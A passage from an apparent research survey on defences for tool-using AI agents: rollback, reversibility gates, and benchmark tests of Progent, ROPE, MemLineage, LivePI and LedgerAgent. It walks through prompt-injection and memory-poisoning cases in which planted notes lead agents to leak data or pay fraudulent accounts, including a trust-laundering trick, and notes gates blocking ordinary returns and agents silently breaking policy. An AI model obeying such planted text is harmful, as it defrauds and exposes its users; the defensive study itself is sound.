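| Reversible (R) | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable (K) | Has no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible (X) | Has no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | A settled payment |

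The first label, "idempotent", is a little confusing because programmers normally use it for any operation that changes nothing further when repeated. Deleting a file is idempotent in this sense, even though it changes the world.

A sent email is in class K because the agent can send a correction. That seems fair for a wrong meeting time but not for version A, where the attacker still has the supplier list after the correction. The class has to depend on the tool call's arguments as well as the tool, as it does in the five-level scale (R0 to R4) in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026).

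From these classes Zhai and colleagues define the reversibility ratio of a task *T*:

ρ(*T*) = (number of available tools in class I or R) / (number of available tools)

An invoice agent might have five tools, which search records, read documents, reserve funds, send email and make payments. The first three are in class I or R, so ρ = 0.6. The ratio is meant to show how hard the task will be to adapt partway through, but it is a crude guide to risk. Adding five more search tools would raise it to 0.8 without making a payment any easier to recover.

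Zhai and colleagues also claim that a run of *n* actions contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with unavoidable costs. This doesn't follow from the definition, because agents don't use all their tools equally often. An agent that typically makes nine searches and one payment per run takes only one such action, but the formula gives a minimum of four.

The paper's central proposition covers cases where an earlier action conflicts with the user's new instructions. In class I, undoing the action has no cost, and in class R, the cost is that of the inverse action. In class K, some cost is unavoidable, and in class X, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. The proof is very short because each case more or less restates a definition. In practice, the proposition means that a better model can't reduce these costs once the action has happened. Tool designers can reduce them,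 for instance by adding a way to cancel or by delaying the irreversible step.

They also propose that the agent return to the point just before the first K or X action that conflicts with the new instructions. It reverses or compensates for the actions after that point where it can, then plans again from there. This goes back far enough to address the conflict while keeping the good work before it. The proof that this choice takes the least effort assumes that going further back never takes less effort, and that only K and X actions can make the earlier work incompatible.

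The second assumption fails when a planted note caused the problem. Suppose the agent reads the note, saves the false account number in the supplier's record, and pays. The bookkeeper then tells it to use only the account in the contract. The rule takes the agent back to just before the payment. The note is still in its context because reading is in class I, and the false number is still in the supplier's record because that edit was exactly reversible.

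Recovery from an attack has to go back to before the agent read the note and find everything that depended on the note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, recommends linking every side effect to the records that justified it, so that anyone who discovers a bad record can identify the effects to compensate. The survey found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

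Zhai and colleagues tested their rule on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. Partway through, the user contradicted the agent's first compensable action. A language model scored the outcomes from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, the rule averaged 3.07 and a complete restart averaged 3.17, a statistically negligible difference. An agent that carried on with the new instructions without undoing anything scored 2.78. The rule discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for the restart.

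The rule therefore saves a lot of work but improves the outcome only modestly. It used about 137,000 tokens per run, compared with about 117,000 for the restart. Since the tools were simulated and there was no attacker, the experiment doesn't show whether a real bank or recipient would cooperate with a compensating action.

### POLAR

Reversibility can also be a condition for running an action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a way to undo each call before allowing it. For each type of task, a person catalogues the tools that change something and how to reverse each one. The software separately keeps a record of the current state. POLAR works backwards from the last call in a proposed sequence, looking up an inverse for each call and checking that any conditions on the inverse hold. It returns either a complete inverse sequence or the first step it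 reaches that has no acceptable inverse.

Each step *u* in the inverse sequence gets a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1. It depends on *w*, the catalogue writer's confidence in the entry:

- An exact inverse scores *w*.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition currently holds, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action scores *w*(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is a weight for what it fails to restore, such as a cancellation fee.
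- An irreversible action, or one with effects outside the system, scores 0.

The score of the whole sequence π is the lowest score among its steps, φ(π) = min φ(*u*). POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete inverse sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a cancellable order with *w* = 0.95 and ℓ = 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes. Adding a bank payment would lower the score to 0 if the catalogue lists payments as irreversible. POLAR would then block the payment in version B along with every legitimate payment, because the score measures only whether an action can be undone.

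Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They ran six models in each setting, attempting 150 runs per model with the gate and 150 without it. With the gate, average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On the airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. On the retail tasks, it fell for five of the six models, including a drop from 0.455 to 0.213 for gpt-oss-120B. The retail calls that POLAR blocked most often were returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which are ordinary customer requests.

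Another of their experiments casts doubt on the airline gains too. They tested the small model Qwen3-8B with a version of POLAR that recognised only exact inverses. The airline catalogue contains no exact inverses, so this version refused nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The two versions had separate baseline runs and their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between them isn't meaningful, but there is no sign that searching for inverses helped more than refusing nearly everything. Perhaps weak agents propose so many wrong changes that blocking almost all changes is an improvement. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm. POLAR never runs the inverse sequences it finds, so the experiments don't show whether those sequences would work.

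### Several agents changing the same records

Undoing an action gets harder when other agents act between the mistake and its reversal. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which one component, the reasoning plane, decides whether an agent may act. Four others enforce its decisions on the network, identities, the machines where agents run, and data. To roll back, the system needs a saved checkpoint and a list of every side effect since then. It runs a compensating action for each side effect, so an approved side effect has to come with instructions for compensating for it. If no compensation is possible, the policy has to authorise the action explicitly.

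Three agents might share the supplier register. The first reads the planted note and changes the supplier's account number. The second uses the new number to pay a different invoice, and the third corrects the supplier's telephone number in the same record. The bookkeeper discovers the fraud and rolls back the first agent's change. Restoring the old account number doesn't recover the second agent's payment. Restoring a saved copy of the whole record also erases the third agent's correction, a kind of loss that Waghmare and Sufi reproduced with real files and databases.

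Tallam adopts a standard database method, optimistic concurrency control, which lets everyone work without waiting and then checks for conflicts. But the paper lists how to detect a conflict between agents as an open problem. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham explain that two database operations broadly conflict if their order matters, and a table can often list the conflicting pairs in advance. Such a table can't show whether changing the register conflicts with a payment, because that depends on whether the paying agent took the account number from the register, so the system has to record what each agent read as well as what it changed. Tallam tested only the core of the decision-making component, with simulated agents, and the reported measurements don't cover rollback.

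### Undo and gates compared by expected loss

A simple calculation shows when undo is a reasonable substitute for a gate. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and *L* the loss if it goes through and nobody recovers anything. With undo, somebody notices the error in time with probability *d* and then recovers a share *r* of the loss. The average share recovered is *dr*, so

expected cost with undo = *pL*(1 − *dr*)

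A gate misses a share *g* of wrong actions and blocks a share *f* of legitimate ones. Each false block costs *B*, for example in staff time, so

expected cost with a gate = *pgL* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

The values below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. In the base case, one payment in 100 is wrong (*p* = 0.01) and the loss is the full invoice (*L* = £4,200). Somebody notices half the errors in time (*d* = 0.5) and recovers 80% of the money lost to them (*r* = 0.8). The gate misses 17% of wrong payments (*g* = 0.17) and blocks 1% of legitimate ones (*f* = 0.01), and each legitimate payment blocked costs £20 (*B* = £20). The other rows differ from the base case only in the values they list.

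| Assumptions | Undo, cost per payment | Gate, cost per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | £25.20 | £7.34 |
| Somebody notices every error and recovers everything (*d* = *r* = 1) | £0.00 | £7.34 |
| The recipient returns nothing (*r* = 0) | £42.00 | £7.34 |
| The gate misses every wrong payment (*g* = 1) | £25.20 | £42.20 |
| The action is worth only £20 (*L* = £20) | £0.12 | £0.23 |

With the base case's gate, undo is cheaper only if *dr* is above about 0.83. At a recovery share of 80%, *dr* can't get that high even if every error is noticed, and the expected cost would still be £8.40. Noticing errors sooner therefore isn't enough if the money is hard to get back.

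With the other base-case values unchanged, undo is cheaper than the gate for losses below about £46. The gate's false blocks cost about 20p per payment whatever the size of the loss, which is more than the gate saves over undo when losses are this small. Undo therefore makes sense for small mistakes, and also for edits to files with saved versions, where *d* and *r* can both be close to 1.

Version B may combine the third and fourth rows. A fraudster returns nothing, and a gate without a trusted register may miss every false account number. Undo then costs £42.00 per payment and the gate £42.20, so neither is better than no defence. A register reduces *g*, while *r* depends mostly on the bank and the fraudster.

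The formulas leave out some of what undoing an action takes, including the time people spend checking results and any fee for compensation. They also don't account for other agents that may already have acted on the error.

If a firm uses both defences and they work independently, the expected cost is *pgL*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *p*)*fB*, or £4.48 in the base case. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because a false account number plausible enough to pass the gate is also likely to look right to the person checking the payment afterwards.

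## Benchmark tests of gates against instructions planted in retrieved text

Nobody can recall the email in version A, so a gate has to stop it before it is sent. The gate has two clues to use, which are that the bookkeeper didn't ask for this action and that the address comes from a stranger's note. Several groups have measured how reliably gates use these clues and how many legitimate actions they also block.

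### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a gate whose policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. One rule might allow Slack messages only to the user alice, and another might let the agent read only the 20 most recent emails. The gate blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an error message with the reason, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

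Writing such a list by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes it from the user's request and proposes changes after each tool result. This is risky because the attacker's text is in those results. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while a person or a fixed setting, such as refusing all additions, decides on any change that adds permissions.

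In version A, the planted note might trick the policy-writing model into proposing permission to email the outside address. The solver would detect the added permission, and the approver could refuse it. The set of permitted calls can't grow without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates could relax its rules when tool results contain an attacker's text. The paper describes a version of Progent that relies mainly on hand-written policies. Requiring approval for updates addresses the risk only if the approver is competent, and an approver set to accept everything would reintroduce it.

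Automatic narrowing can also cause harm. Suppose the policy allows payments to any account, and the model reads the false account number from version B. If the model then proposes restricting payments to that account, the change would take effect automatically because it only removes permissions. The gate would then allow the fraudulent payment and block the legitimate one.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of tests for agents that use tools, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent stayed about as useful on both. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but its tasks are short. Longer tasks, where the agent works out what to do as it goes, would probably need approval more often. Progent also adds more delay on longer tasks, because the model reconsiders the policy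 after every tool result.

### ROPE

A policy written from the request alone tends to block values that the user expected the agent to look up. *ROPE* (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement; Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking where each value came from. CaMeL and FIDES also track sources, but ROPE uses the request to determine which sources are acceptable for each argument.

1. Once for each set of tools, the developers list every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with the arguments an attacker could use to do harm. Each of these arguments gets a default rule about where its value may come from. For the tests, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted this table and the researchers reviewed it.
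2. At the start of a task, a language model called the router reads the user's request, the table and some trusted account facts, such as the user's contacts. It reads no retrieved content. It lists the sources that the user pointed to, and can replace any default rule that doesn't suit the task.
3. Software combines the defaults and replacements into a policy that stays fixed until the task ends.
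4. As the agent works, software labels each piece of retrieved content with its source. It relies on the platform's own information, such as an email's verified sender, and ignores what the content claims. When the agent proposes a call that changes something, the gate checks every listed argument against its rule. Calls that only read always run.

Only the router uses a language model, so planted text cannot influence the check itself. The rules come from a small fixed vocabulary.

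| Rule | Values the gate accepts | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | Those in the user's request or account identity | A new password |
| SOURCED | The same, plus those in content from a source the user named | The recipient of a payment or email |
| RECORD | Those allowed by PROMPT, plus those in protected fields of the user's own records | A product in a repeat order |
| CONST or ONEOF | Only those the router has listed | A target named in the request |
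| EXPLICIT | None, unless the router has named the target | Deleting a code repository |
| DEST | Any file path outside credential and system folders | Where to save a download |
| FREE | Any | Wording the user has left to the agent |

Suppose the bookkeeper writes, "Pay £4,200 to the account in the email from accounts@supplier.example." The payment's recipient has the rule SOURCED, and the router lists that address as a named source. The agent retrieves two emails, one of which comes from the supplier's verified address and gives the account number 20481632. The other is the attacker's note, which claims to come from the supplier but has a different verified sender, and gives 77015598.

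If the agent proposes paying 20481632, the gate finds the full number in the supplier's email and allows the payment. If the note misleads the agent into proposing 77015598, the gate finds that number only in the note and blocks the payment. The gate also blocks the email in version A, because the outside address appears only in the note.

The gate allows the honest payment only because the bookkeeper named a sender whom the mail system could verify. If the account number is in an ordinary invoice file, ROPE blocks the payment whether or not the number is genuine. Anyone may have written into a file or web page, so ROPE treats everything in it as untrusted, even when the user names the file. In one test with no attacker present, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it according to the instructions in the bill. The gate blocked the payment because the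 payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

A firm with a trusted supplier register could use the RECORD rule instead, but the register must stay trustworthy while the agent works. Otherwise, the agent could save a false account number in the register and later pay that account with the gate's approval. Ma and colleagues prove that this can't happen if any rule for writing to a protected field is at least as strict as the rules for using it afterwards. In effect, the gate checks the number both when the agent saves it and when the agent pays.

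The gate requires a complete match, so a trusted email that mentions notevil.com doesn't make evil.com acceptable. Every entry in a recipient list has to pass, so an attacker can't add an extra address to a legitimate list.

The table for AgentDojo's banking tasks lists the recipient of a payment but not the amount, so the gate would not stop an agent from following a planted instruction to pay the right supplier £42,000. It would also miss the fake notice in *VIGIL* that changed only the amount. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that numbers an agent calculates are hard to check by source, because they may not appear in any document.

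They also prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write never reaches an argument with a PROMPT, SOURCED or RECORD rule. The proof assumes that the platform identifies sources correctly, that protected records start out clean and that the table is complete. The assumption about sources fails if an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox. They show that rewording the planted text can't change the gate's decision about a given value, though it can still change which calls the agent attempts.

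### ROPE's results

Ma and colleagues ran most of their tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attacked cases for each model. Its tasks often require the agent to revise its plan after reading something. They compared ROPE with eleven other defences, including Progent and DRIFT, which predicts the agent's steps from the request and checks later actions against them. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed without an attacker, then the attack success rate.

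| Agent's model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% / 49.6% | 6.7% / 14.6% | 18.3% / 3.2% | 36.7% / 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 37.4% | 6.7% / 1.7% | 30.0% / 0.8% | 45.0% / 0.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.7% / 50.8% | 1.7% / 7.0% | 18.3% / 2.6% | 21.7% / 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% / 61.8% | 10.0% / 17.1% | 31.7% / 7.1% | 45.0% / 0.2% |

ROPE has the lowest attack success rate in every row and completes 59% to 84% as many tasks as the undefended agent. With GPT-4o-mini, it completes 22 tasks to DRIFT's 11, but with Gemini-2.5-Flash it completes only two more than DRIFT. CaMeL completes no tasks with any of the models.

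ROPE's advantage is clearest when the user names an action but leaves a value for the agent to find. In one task, the user asks the agent to email Lily a summary of a document she shared. DRIFT guessed her address before reading anything, then rejected the real address because it didn't match the guess. ROPE accepted the address because it came from Lily's email. On tasks of this type, ROPE completed 44.2% on average and DRIFT completed 24.2%.

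Progent did much worse here than in its designers' own tests, probably because AgentDyn's tasks need new permissions partway through. The comparison may be a little harsh, because Progent's results depend on who approves those permissions, and a person who knew the task would probably approve the useful ones. On AgentDojo, where requests are more specific, Progent and DRIFT performed about as well as ROPE.

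ROPE's results depend heavily on which model serves as the router. With the default rules alone, GPT-4o-mini completed 25.0% of AgentDyn tasks and no attacks succeeded. Adding Claude Opus 4.8 as the router raised completion to 36.7% and attack success to 0.3%. Cheaper routers did no better than the defaults. Gemini-3-Flash loosened 67 rules across the 60 tasks, compared with two for Opus, and attack success rose to 5.8%. Discarding every loosened rule stopped all attacks for every router tested, but with the cheaper ones the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks. ROPE therefore adds one call to a strong model at the start of each task. The later checks only compare strings, so they should add little delay.

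Ma and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defence. The program AutoDojo rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds, using the results of earlier attempts against the live defence. On AgentDyn, this raised attack success against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% with Qwen3-235B but had a negligible effect on ROPE. They also tried AgentLAB, a set of attacks on AgentDojo's settings that spread a malicious goal over several steps. With Qwen3-235B, the attacks succeeded in 15.1% of cases against Progent and 25.4% against DRIFT. None succeeded against ROPE with any of the three models tested.

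This is good evidence that clever wording doesn't defeat ROPE. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who can choose a different goal, because AutoDojo changes the wording of an attack but keeps its goal. The attacks that did get through suggest which goals such an attacker would choose. Across both benchmarks, 51 of 3,407 attacked runs succeeded before any adaptation:

- In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, for example a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. The agent made no harmful tool call, so the gate had nothing to check.
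- In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named.
- In seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to content that an attacker could write.

Most of the false blocks resemble the electricity bill. Without an attacker, agents using ROPE failed 215 of 411 tasks, and the gate had refused a call in 96 of those failures. In 83 of the 96, the legitimate value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. The gate refused nothing in the other 119 failures, and the undefended agent also failed 100 of those tasks.

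### MemLineage

ROPE checks values within a single task, but planted text can also survive in an agent's memory. Suppose the agent summarises the shared mailbox on Monday and saves a note of a finance procedure, planted by the attacker, that requires emailing the supplier list to an outside auditor after each payment. On Friday, the agent retrieves only that note while making another payment. A digital signature would correctly show that the agent wrote the note, but not where the procedure came from.

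Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, address this by recording what each memory came from. Every entry in their system, MemLineage, has a trust level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted content, 2 for derived from untrusted content and 3 for external. It also lists the content that was in the agent's context when the agent wrote it, its parents, with a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly each parent influenced it. A new memory *c* takes the worst level among its influential parents:

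trust(*c*) = max trust(*p*), over parents *p* with weight *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

If the attacker's note has a weight of 0.9 and the threshold τ is 0.3, Monday's memory inherits level 3 and still has it on Friday. The simplest way to set the weights is to give every retrieved parent a weight of 1, which misses no recorded parent but labels too much as untrusted. A more selective method is to have another language model estimate how much each parent contributed. If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, the memory counts as trusted, which is a risky default.

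Before a sensitive action such as a payment or email, the gate makes two checks. It finds the worst trust level among the memories that the call's arguments mention. It also applies a rule for each argument about which kinds of source may supply it. For example, a trusted bill may supply the recipient of a payment, but an item from an outsider's to-do list may not, even if both are in the agent's context. The gate then returns one of five verdicts:

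- Allow runs the call.
- Deny refuses it.
- Require-user asks a person to decide.
- Strip-and-retry removes the untrusted memories from the agent's context and asks it to propose an action again.
- Repair-and-retry replaces an argument from an unauthorised source with a value from an authorised one, and records the change.

Whoever runs the system chooses how the gate responds to a problem. On Friday, strip-and-retry would suit the bookkeeper, because the payment could go ahead without the false procedure. Repair-and-retry suits version B better, because the firm's records may contain the right account number.

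Ouyang and Hou first ran three memory attacks in a scripted test, with no live model. Signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. Because the script fixes the agent's behaviour, these results show that the mechanism works but not how often attacks would succeed.

They also tested live models on a case close to the bookkeeper's. The agent summarised a supplier's untrusted document into memory, then retrieved the summary in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex tried to send the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20%). No email got through with MemLineage, but with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini.

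Another test used GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent in six AgentDojo cases, each pairing a banking task with an attack. Ordinary attacks succeeded against the undefended agent only once, so Ouyang and Hou repeated the test with an agent set up to trust instructions in tool results.

| Defence, with the trusting agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
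| Deny | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Strip-and-retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Repair-and-retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Strip-and-retry blocked so many calls because the agent often proposed the same bad action again. Repair-and-retry avoided most of this, but the researchers supplied the correct recipient and amount from the benchmark's own answers, as a stand-in for authenticated company records. The result suggests what the gate could do with reliable records, but doesn't show that an agent could find the right values by itself.

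With the simple weights, MemLineage took about 0.2 milliseconds to write a memory and about 0.7 milliseconds to verify and label eight retrieved memories. Asking a model for the weights would add a model call for every memory written.

Ouyang and Hou also compared rules for individual arguments with a policy that blocks any sensitive action once untrusted text is in the context. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted content, the stricter policy allowed no actions to complete. The argument rules blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and still allowed nine actions to complete. In FORGE's results, checking individual arguments also preserved more of the agent's work.

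Attackers who know how MemLineage works can get around its default settings. In one scripted case, the agent summarised the planted text five times, and the weight assigned to each step was 30% lower than the previous one. The fifth weight was 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, below the threshold of 0.3, so the last summary counted as trusted. The attack also succeeded when the agent saved a memory without recording its parents, or when trusted content reduced the weight of the planted text to 0.2. Stricter settings stopped all three attacks, but refusing sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parents also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly.

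### LivePI

*LivePI* tests a more realistic setup. It runs OpenClaw, an AI agent that can browse, run code and use messaging accounts, on a real virtual machine. The agent has working test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The benchmark has 169 cases and five attack goals. One goal, much like version A, is to send a summary of the user's private inbox to an outsider.

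Without the added defence, attacks succeeded in 10.7% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.3-Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 fell in between. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded with all five models. OpenClaw marks tool results differently from user messages, but it marks group messages as coming from the user, so the models probably treated a stranger's message as the user's request. Progent and ROPE would be vulnerable to the same mistake, because both treat the user's request as trusted.

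The defence has two layers. The first is a filter that searches text for suspicious patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions or reveal secrets, before the model reads it. LivePI places the filter in front of the gate because the gate acts only when the model proposes a tool call. By then, planted text may already have changed the agent's plan or its answer to the user. Only an earlier layer could prevent harm such as the hotel recommendations that got past ROPE. However, attackers can easily evade pattern matching by rewording their instructions, so relying on the filter alone would be unwise.

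The second layer is the gate, which uses fixed rules to allow a tool call, hold it for a person to review or block it. The decision depends on the tool, its arguments, the filter's findings and whether the session already contains suspect content. For example, the gate can treat a command that lists harmless files differently from one that sends a password to a stranger.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence reduced attack success from 27.2% to zero, stopping all 46 attacks that had worked before. But the designers added seven custom rules for the resources that the attacks targeted, such as wallet credentials, and they state that the result doesn't show general protection. They reran the existing attacks and didn't write new ones to defeat the defence. Actions held for review also counted as stopped, on the assumption that the person would refuse them.

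A test on 123 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, PinchBench, measured how often the gate interrupted work. The gate held eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. Many of the tools in these tasks weren't covered by the custom rules, so a firm with more sensitive tools would probably see more interruptions. Each held call also waits for a reviewer, which could add much more delay than the software does.

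### Which results can be compared

Ma and colleagues tested each defence with the same tasks, models and attacks, so their results allow the fairest comparison. They also corrected three scoring rules that could count a blocked attack as successful. But they designed ROPE for the kind of open-ended task in AgentDyn, and some of them also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

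Progent's 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo can't be compared with ROPE's 3.7% to 4.6%, because Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office setting and used their own corrected scoring. The zeros for MemLineage and LivePI also don't show that either is safer than ROPE, since one comes from six pairs and the other from a policy written for the attacks in the test.

The size of a reduction is also a poor basis for comparison, because it depends on how easily the undefended agent is fooled. On the same six banking pairs, changing the agent's instructions and the form of the attack raised the number of successful attacks from one to six. MemLineage could then be credited with stopping six attacks instead of one, even though the gate had not changed.

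Measures of false blocks also differ, with ROPE reporting completed tasks and LivePI reporting interrupted calls. LivePI's nine interruptions amounted to 1% of calls, but PinchBench tasks averaged about seven calls each, so the interruptions could have affected up to 7% of the tasks.

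## Benchmark tests of gates against false facts and broken business rules

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied planted documents that contain a false claim but no instructions, as in version B. Their agent tests software for security weaknesses. It searches a library of 8,651 write-ups by other testers, then decides what to try. The researchers tested it on 22 targets, made up of 11 practice puzzles and 11 publicly known vulnerabilities in real software. For each target, they added one false write-up, which took 30 to 60 minutes to produce.

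An agent counted as misled only if its plan depended on a claim that appeared nowhere but in the false write-up. Some misled agents dismissed a real weakness or looked for one that didn't exist. Others pursued the right weakness by a method that couldn't work. Park and colleagues also compared Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini on up to nine of the puzzles, with no correct write-up alongside the false one. The false write-up misled the agent in all 23 combinations of puzzle and model they tried. They had selected these puzzles, so the result doesn't show how often false documents mislead agents in general.

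### What an agent can check for itself

Park and colleagues explain their results with a three-level "verification boundary", which depends on the evidence an agent could use to reject a claim:

- At level 1, material the agent already has, such as source code, settles the question. Agents almost never adopted these false claims.
- At level 2, the material doesn't settle it, but the model may have learned enough in training to reject the claim. Results depended on the model, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted.
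- At level 3, the claim concerns something like the behaviour of outside software while it runs, which neither the material nor the model's knowledge covers. Agents almost always adopted these claims.

Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about all three well-documented real vulnerabilities. It accepted the false claims about seven of the other eight, which became public after its training data ended. The levels fit these results very well, but the researchers assigned them partly by looking at which claims the agents had adopted, so the close fit is weak evidence that someone could predict a new claim's level in advance.

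The false account number in version B is a level 3 claim, and access to a trusted supplier register would move it to level 1.

Two simple remedies helped in some conditions. The first was telling the agent to separate claims it could check from claims it couldn't. On five level 3 puzzles, this cut adoption from 100% to about zero, because the agent set the claim aside and worked from the source code. The bookkeeper's agent has no such alternative, since it can't pay without an account number. The second, retrieving several sources and comparing them, helped substantially when the library contained correct write-ups, but not when the false one was the only source. Park and colleagues didn't test an attacker who publishes several false write-ups that agree with one another.

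None of the agents looked unprompted for the missing evidence, such as the exact version of a component in use. A gate can do this by checking the relevant record before every change.

### Reading the database before a write

Several groups have tested such gates on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Kang and colleagues used for POLAR. The agent receives a company's written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model plays the customer. At the end, software checks whether the database is in the right state and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. There are 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecoms tasks. In the telecoms tasks, the customer can also change things, such as settings on their phone.

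The benchmark's main score is pass^k, the chance that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, and higher values of *k* measure consistency.

The airline tools carry out any correctly formatted request, even if the policy forbids it. An agent can cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error and tell the customer that nothing went wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call this a silent wrong state. It accounted for 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o-mini.

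They wrote four gates, each a short piece of code that compares a proposed change with the database but can't change anything itself. If a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The table shows how often each gate blocked a call and how often the benchmark's reference solution also avoided that call.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Is this booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
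| Has the agent read the record it wants to change? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the baggage change match the passenger's allowance? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 9 |

With the gates, pass^1 rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new runs of each task, pass^1 rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Pass^5, which measures consistency, rose more, from 8.0% to 26.0%. The gain was 19.2 percentage points on tasks where a gate blocked something, and a statistically negligible 5.0 points on the rest.

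The repetition makes luck an unlikely explanation for the gain, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show that the gates would work as well on new ones. Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, so a fixed rule can be consistently wrong. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test had only five runs per task and wasn't repeated, and the gain could plausibly be as small as 0.4 points.

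One airline task directly tests a false fact: the customer misdescribes the booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate, which reads the real details from the database, passed all 16 attempts. Agents without the gate passed at most one of 16. Firmer instructions probably wouldn't help here, because the model already has the rule and is mistaken about the facts.

Blocking a bad call doesn't guarantee that the agent finds a good one. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. Gates also add little where the tools already enforce the policy. On eight retail tasks with such tools, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, mostly because of a mistake in a gate's code.

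These gates don't fail closed. If one crashes, the call runs anyway, which avoids adding false blocks to the experiment.

### LedgerAgent

The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* query the database themselves. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a ledger of the records the agent has read. Software files each successful result under a fixed heading, such as the order number, and shows the whole ledger to the model at every turn. Because a change to a record may not have worked, the ledger shows the new version only after the agent reads the record again.

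Before each change, a gate checks the proposed call against the ledger using 28 hand-written conditions (10 for the airline, 12 for retail and 6 for telecoms). The gate can allow the call, return it with an explanation or refuse it outright.

In one retail task, a customer returned a tablet and asked for the $989.70 refund to go to their Mastercard. The agent agreed and proposed the refund call. The card was on the customer's profile, so a check that it belonged to the customer would have passed. But the customer had paid with a gift card, and the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file. The gate found the gift card payment in the order's history and sent the call back to the agent. The customer then accepted a refund to the gift card.

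Uddin and colleagues compared LedgerAgent with an ordinary agent with the same model and tools. They added 20 telehealth tasks from another benchmark. Each cell gives pass^1 first without LedgerAgent, then with it.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0% → 74.0% | 57.5% → 70.6% | 90.8% → 76.5% | 15.0% → 25.0% |
| GLM-5 | 66.5% → 76.0% | 61.0% → 67.1% | 80.3% → 75.9% | 20.0% → 27.5% |
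| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.5% → 63.0% | 33.6% → 58.1% | 81.8% → 74.8% | 18.8% → 28.8% |

Retail improved most clearly, while telecoms got worse for all three models. Nearly all the remaining telecoms failures came from steps the agent never took, which a gate can't supply. But consistency on telecoms improved for GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, whose pass^4 rose by 11.4 and 5.3 points.

Telehealth had no gate conditions, so any improvement there came from showing the model an organised list of records. The gains elsewhere probably combine this effect with the gate's, and these comparisons don't separate the two.

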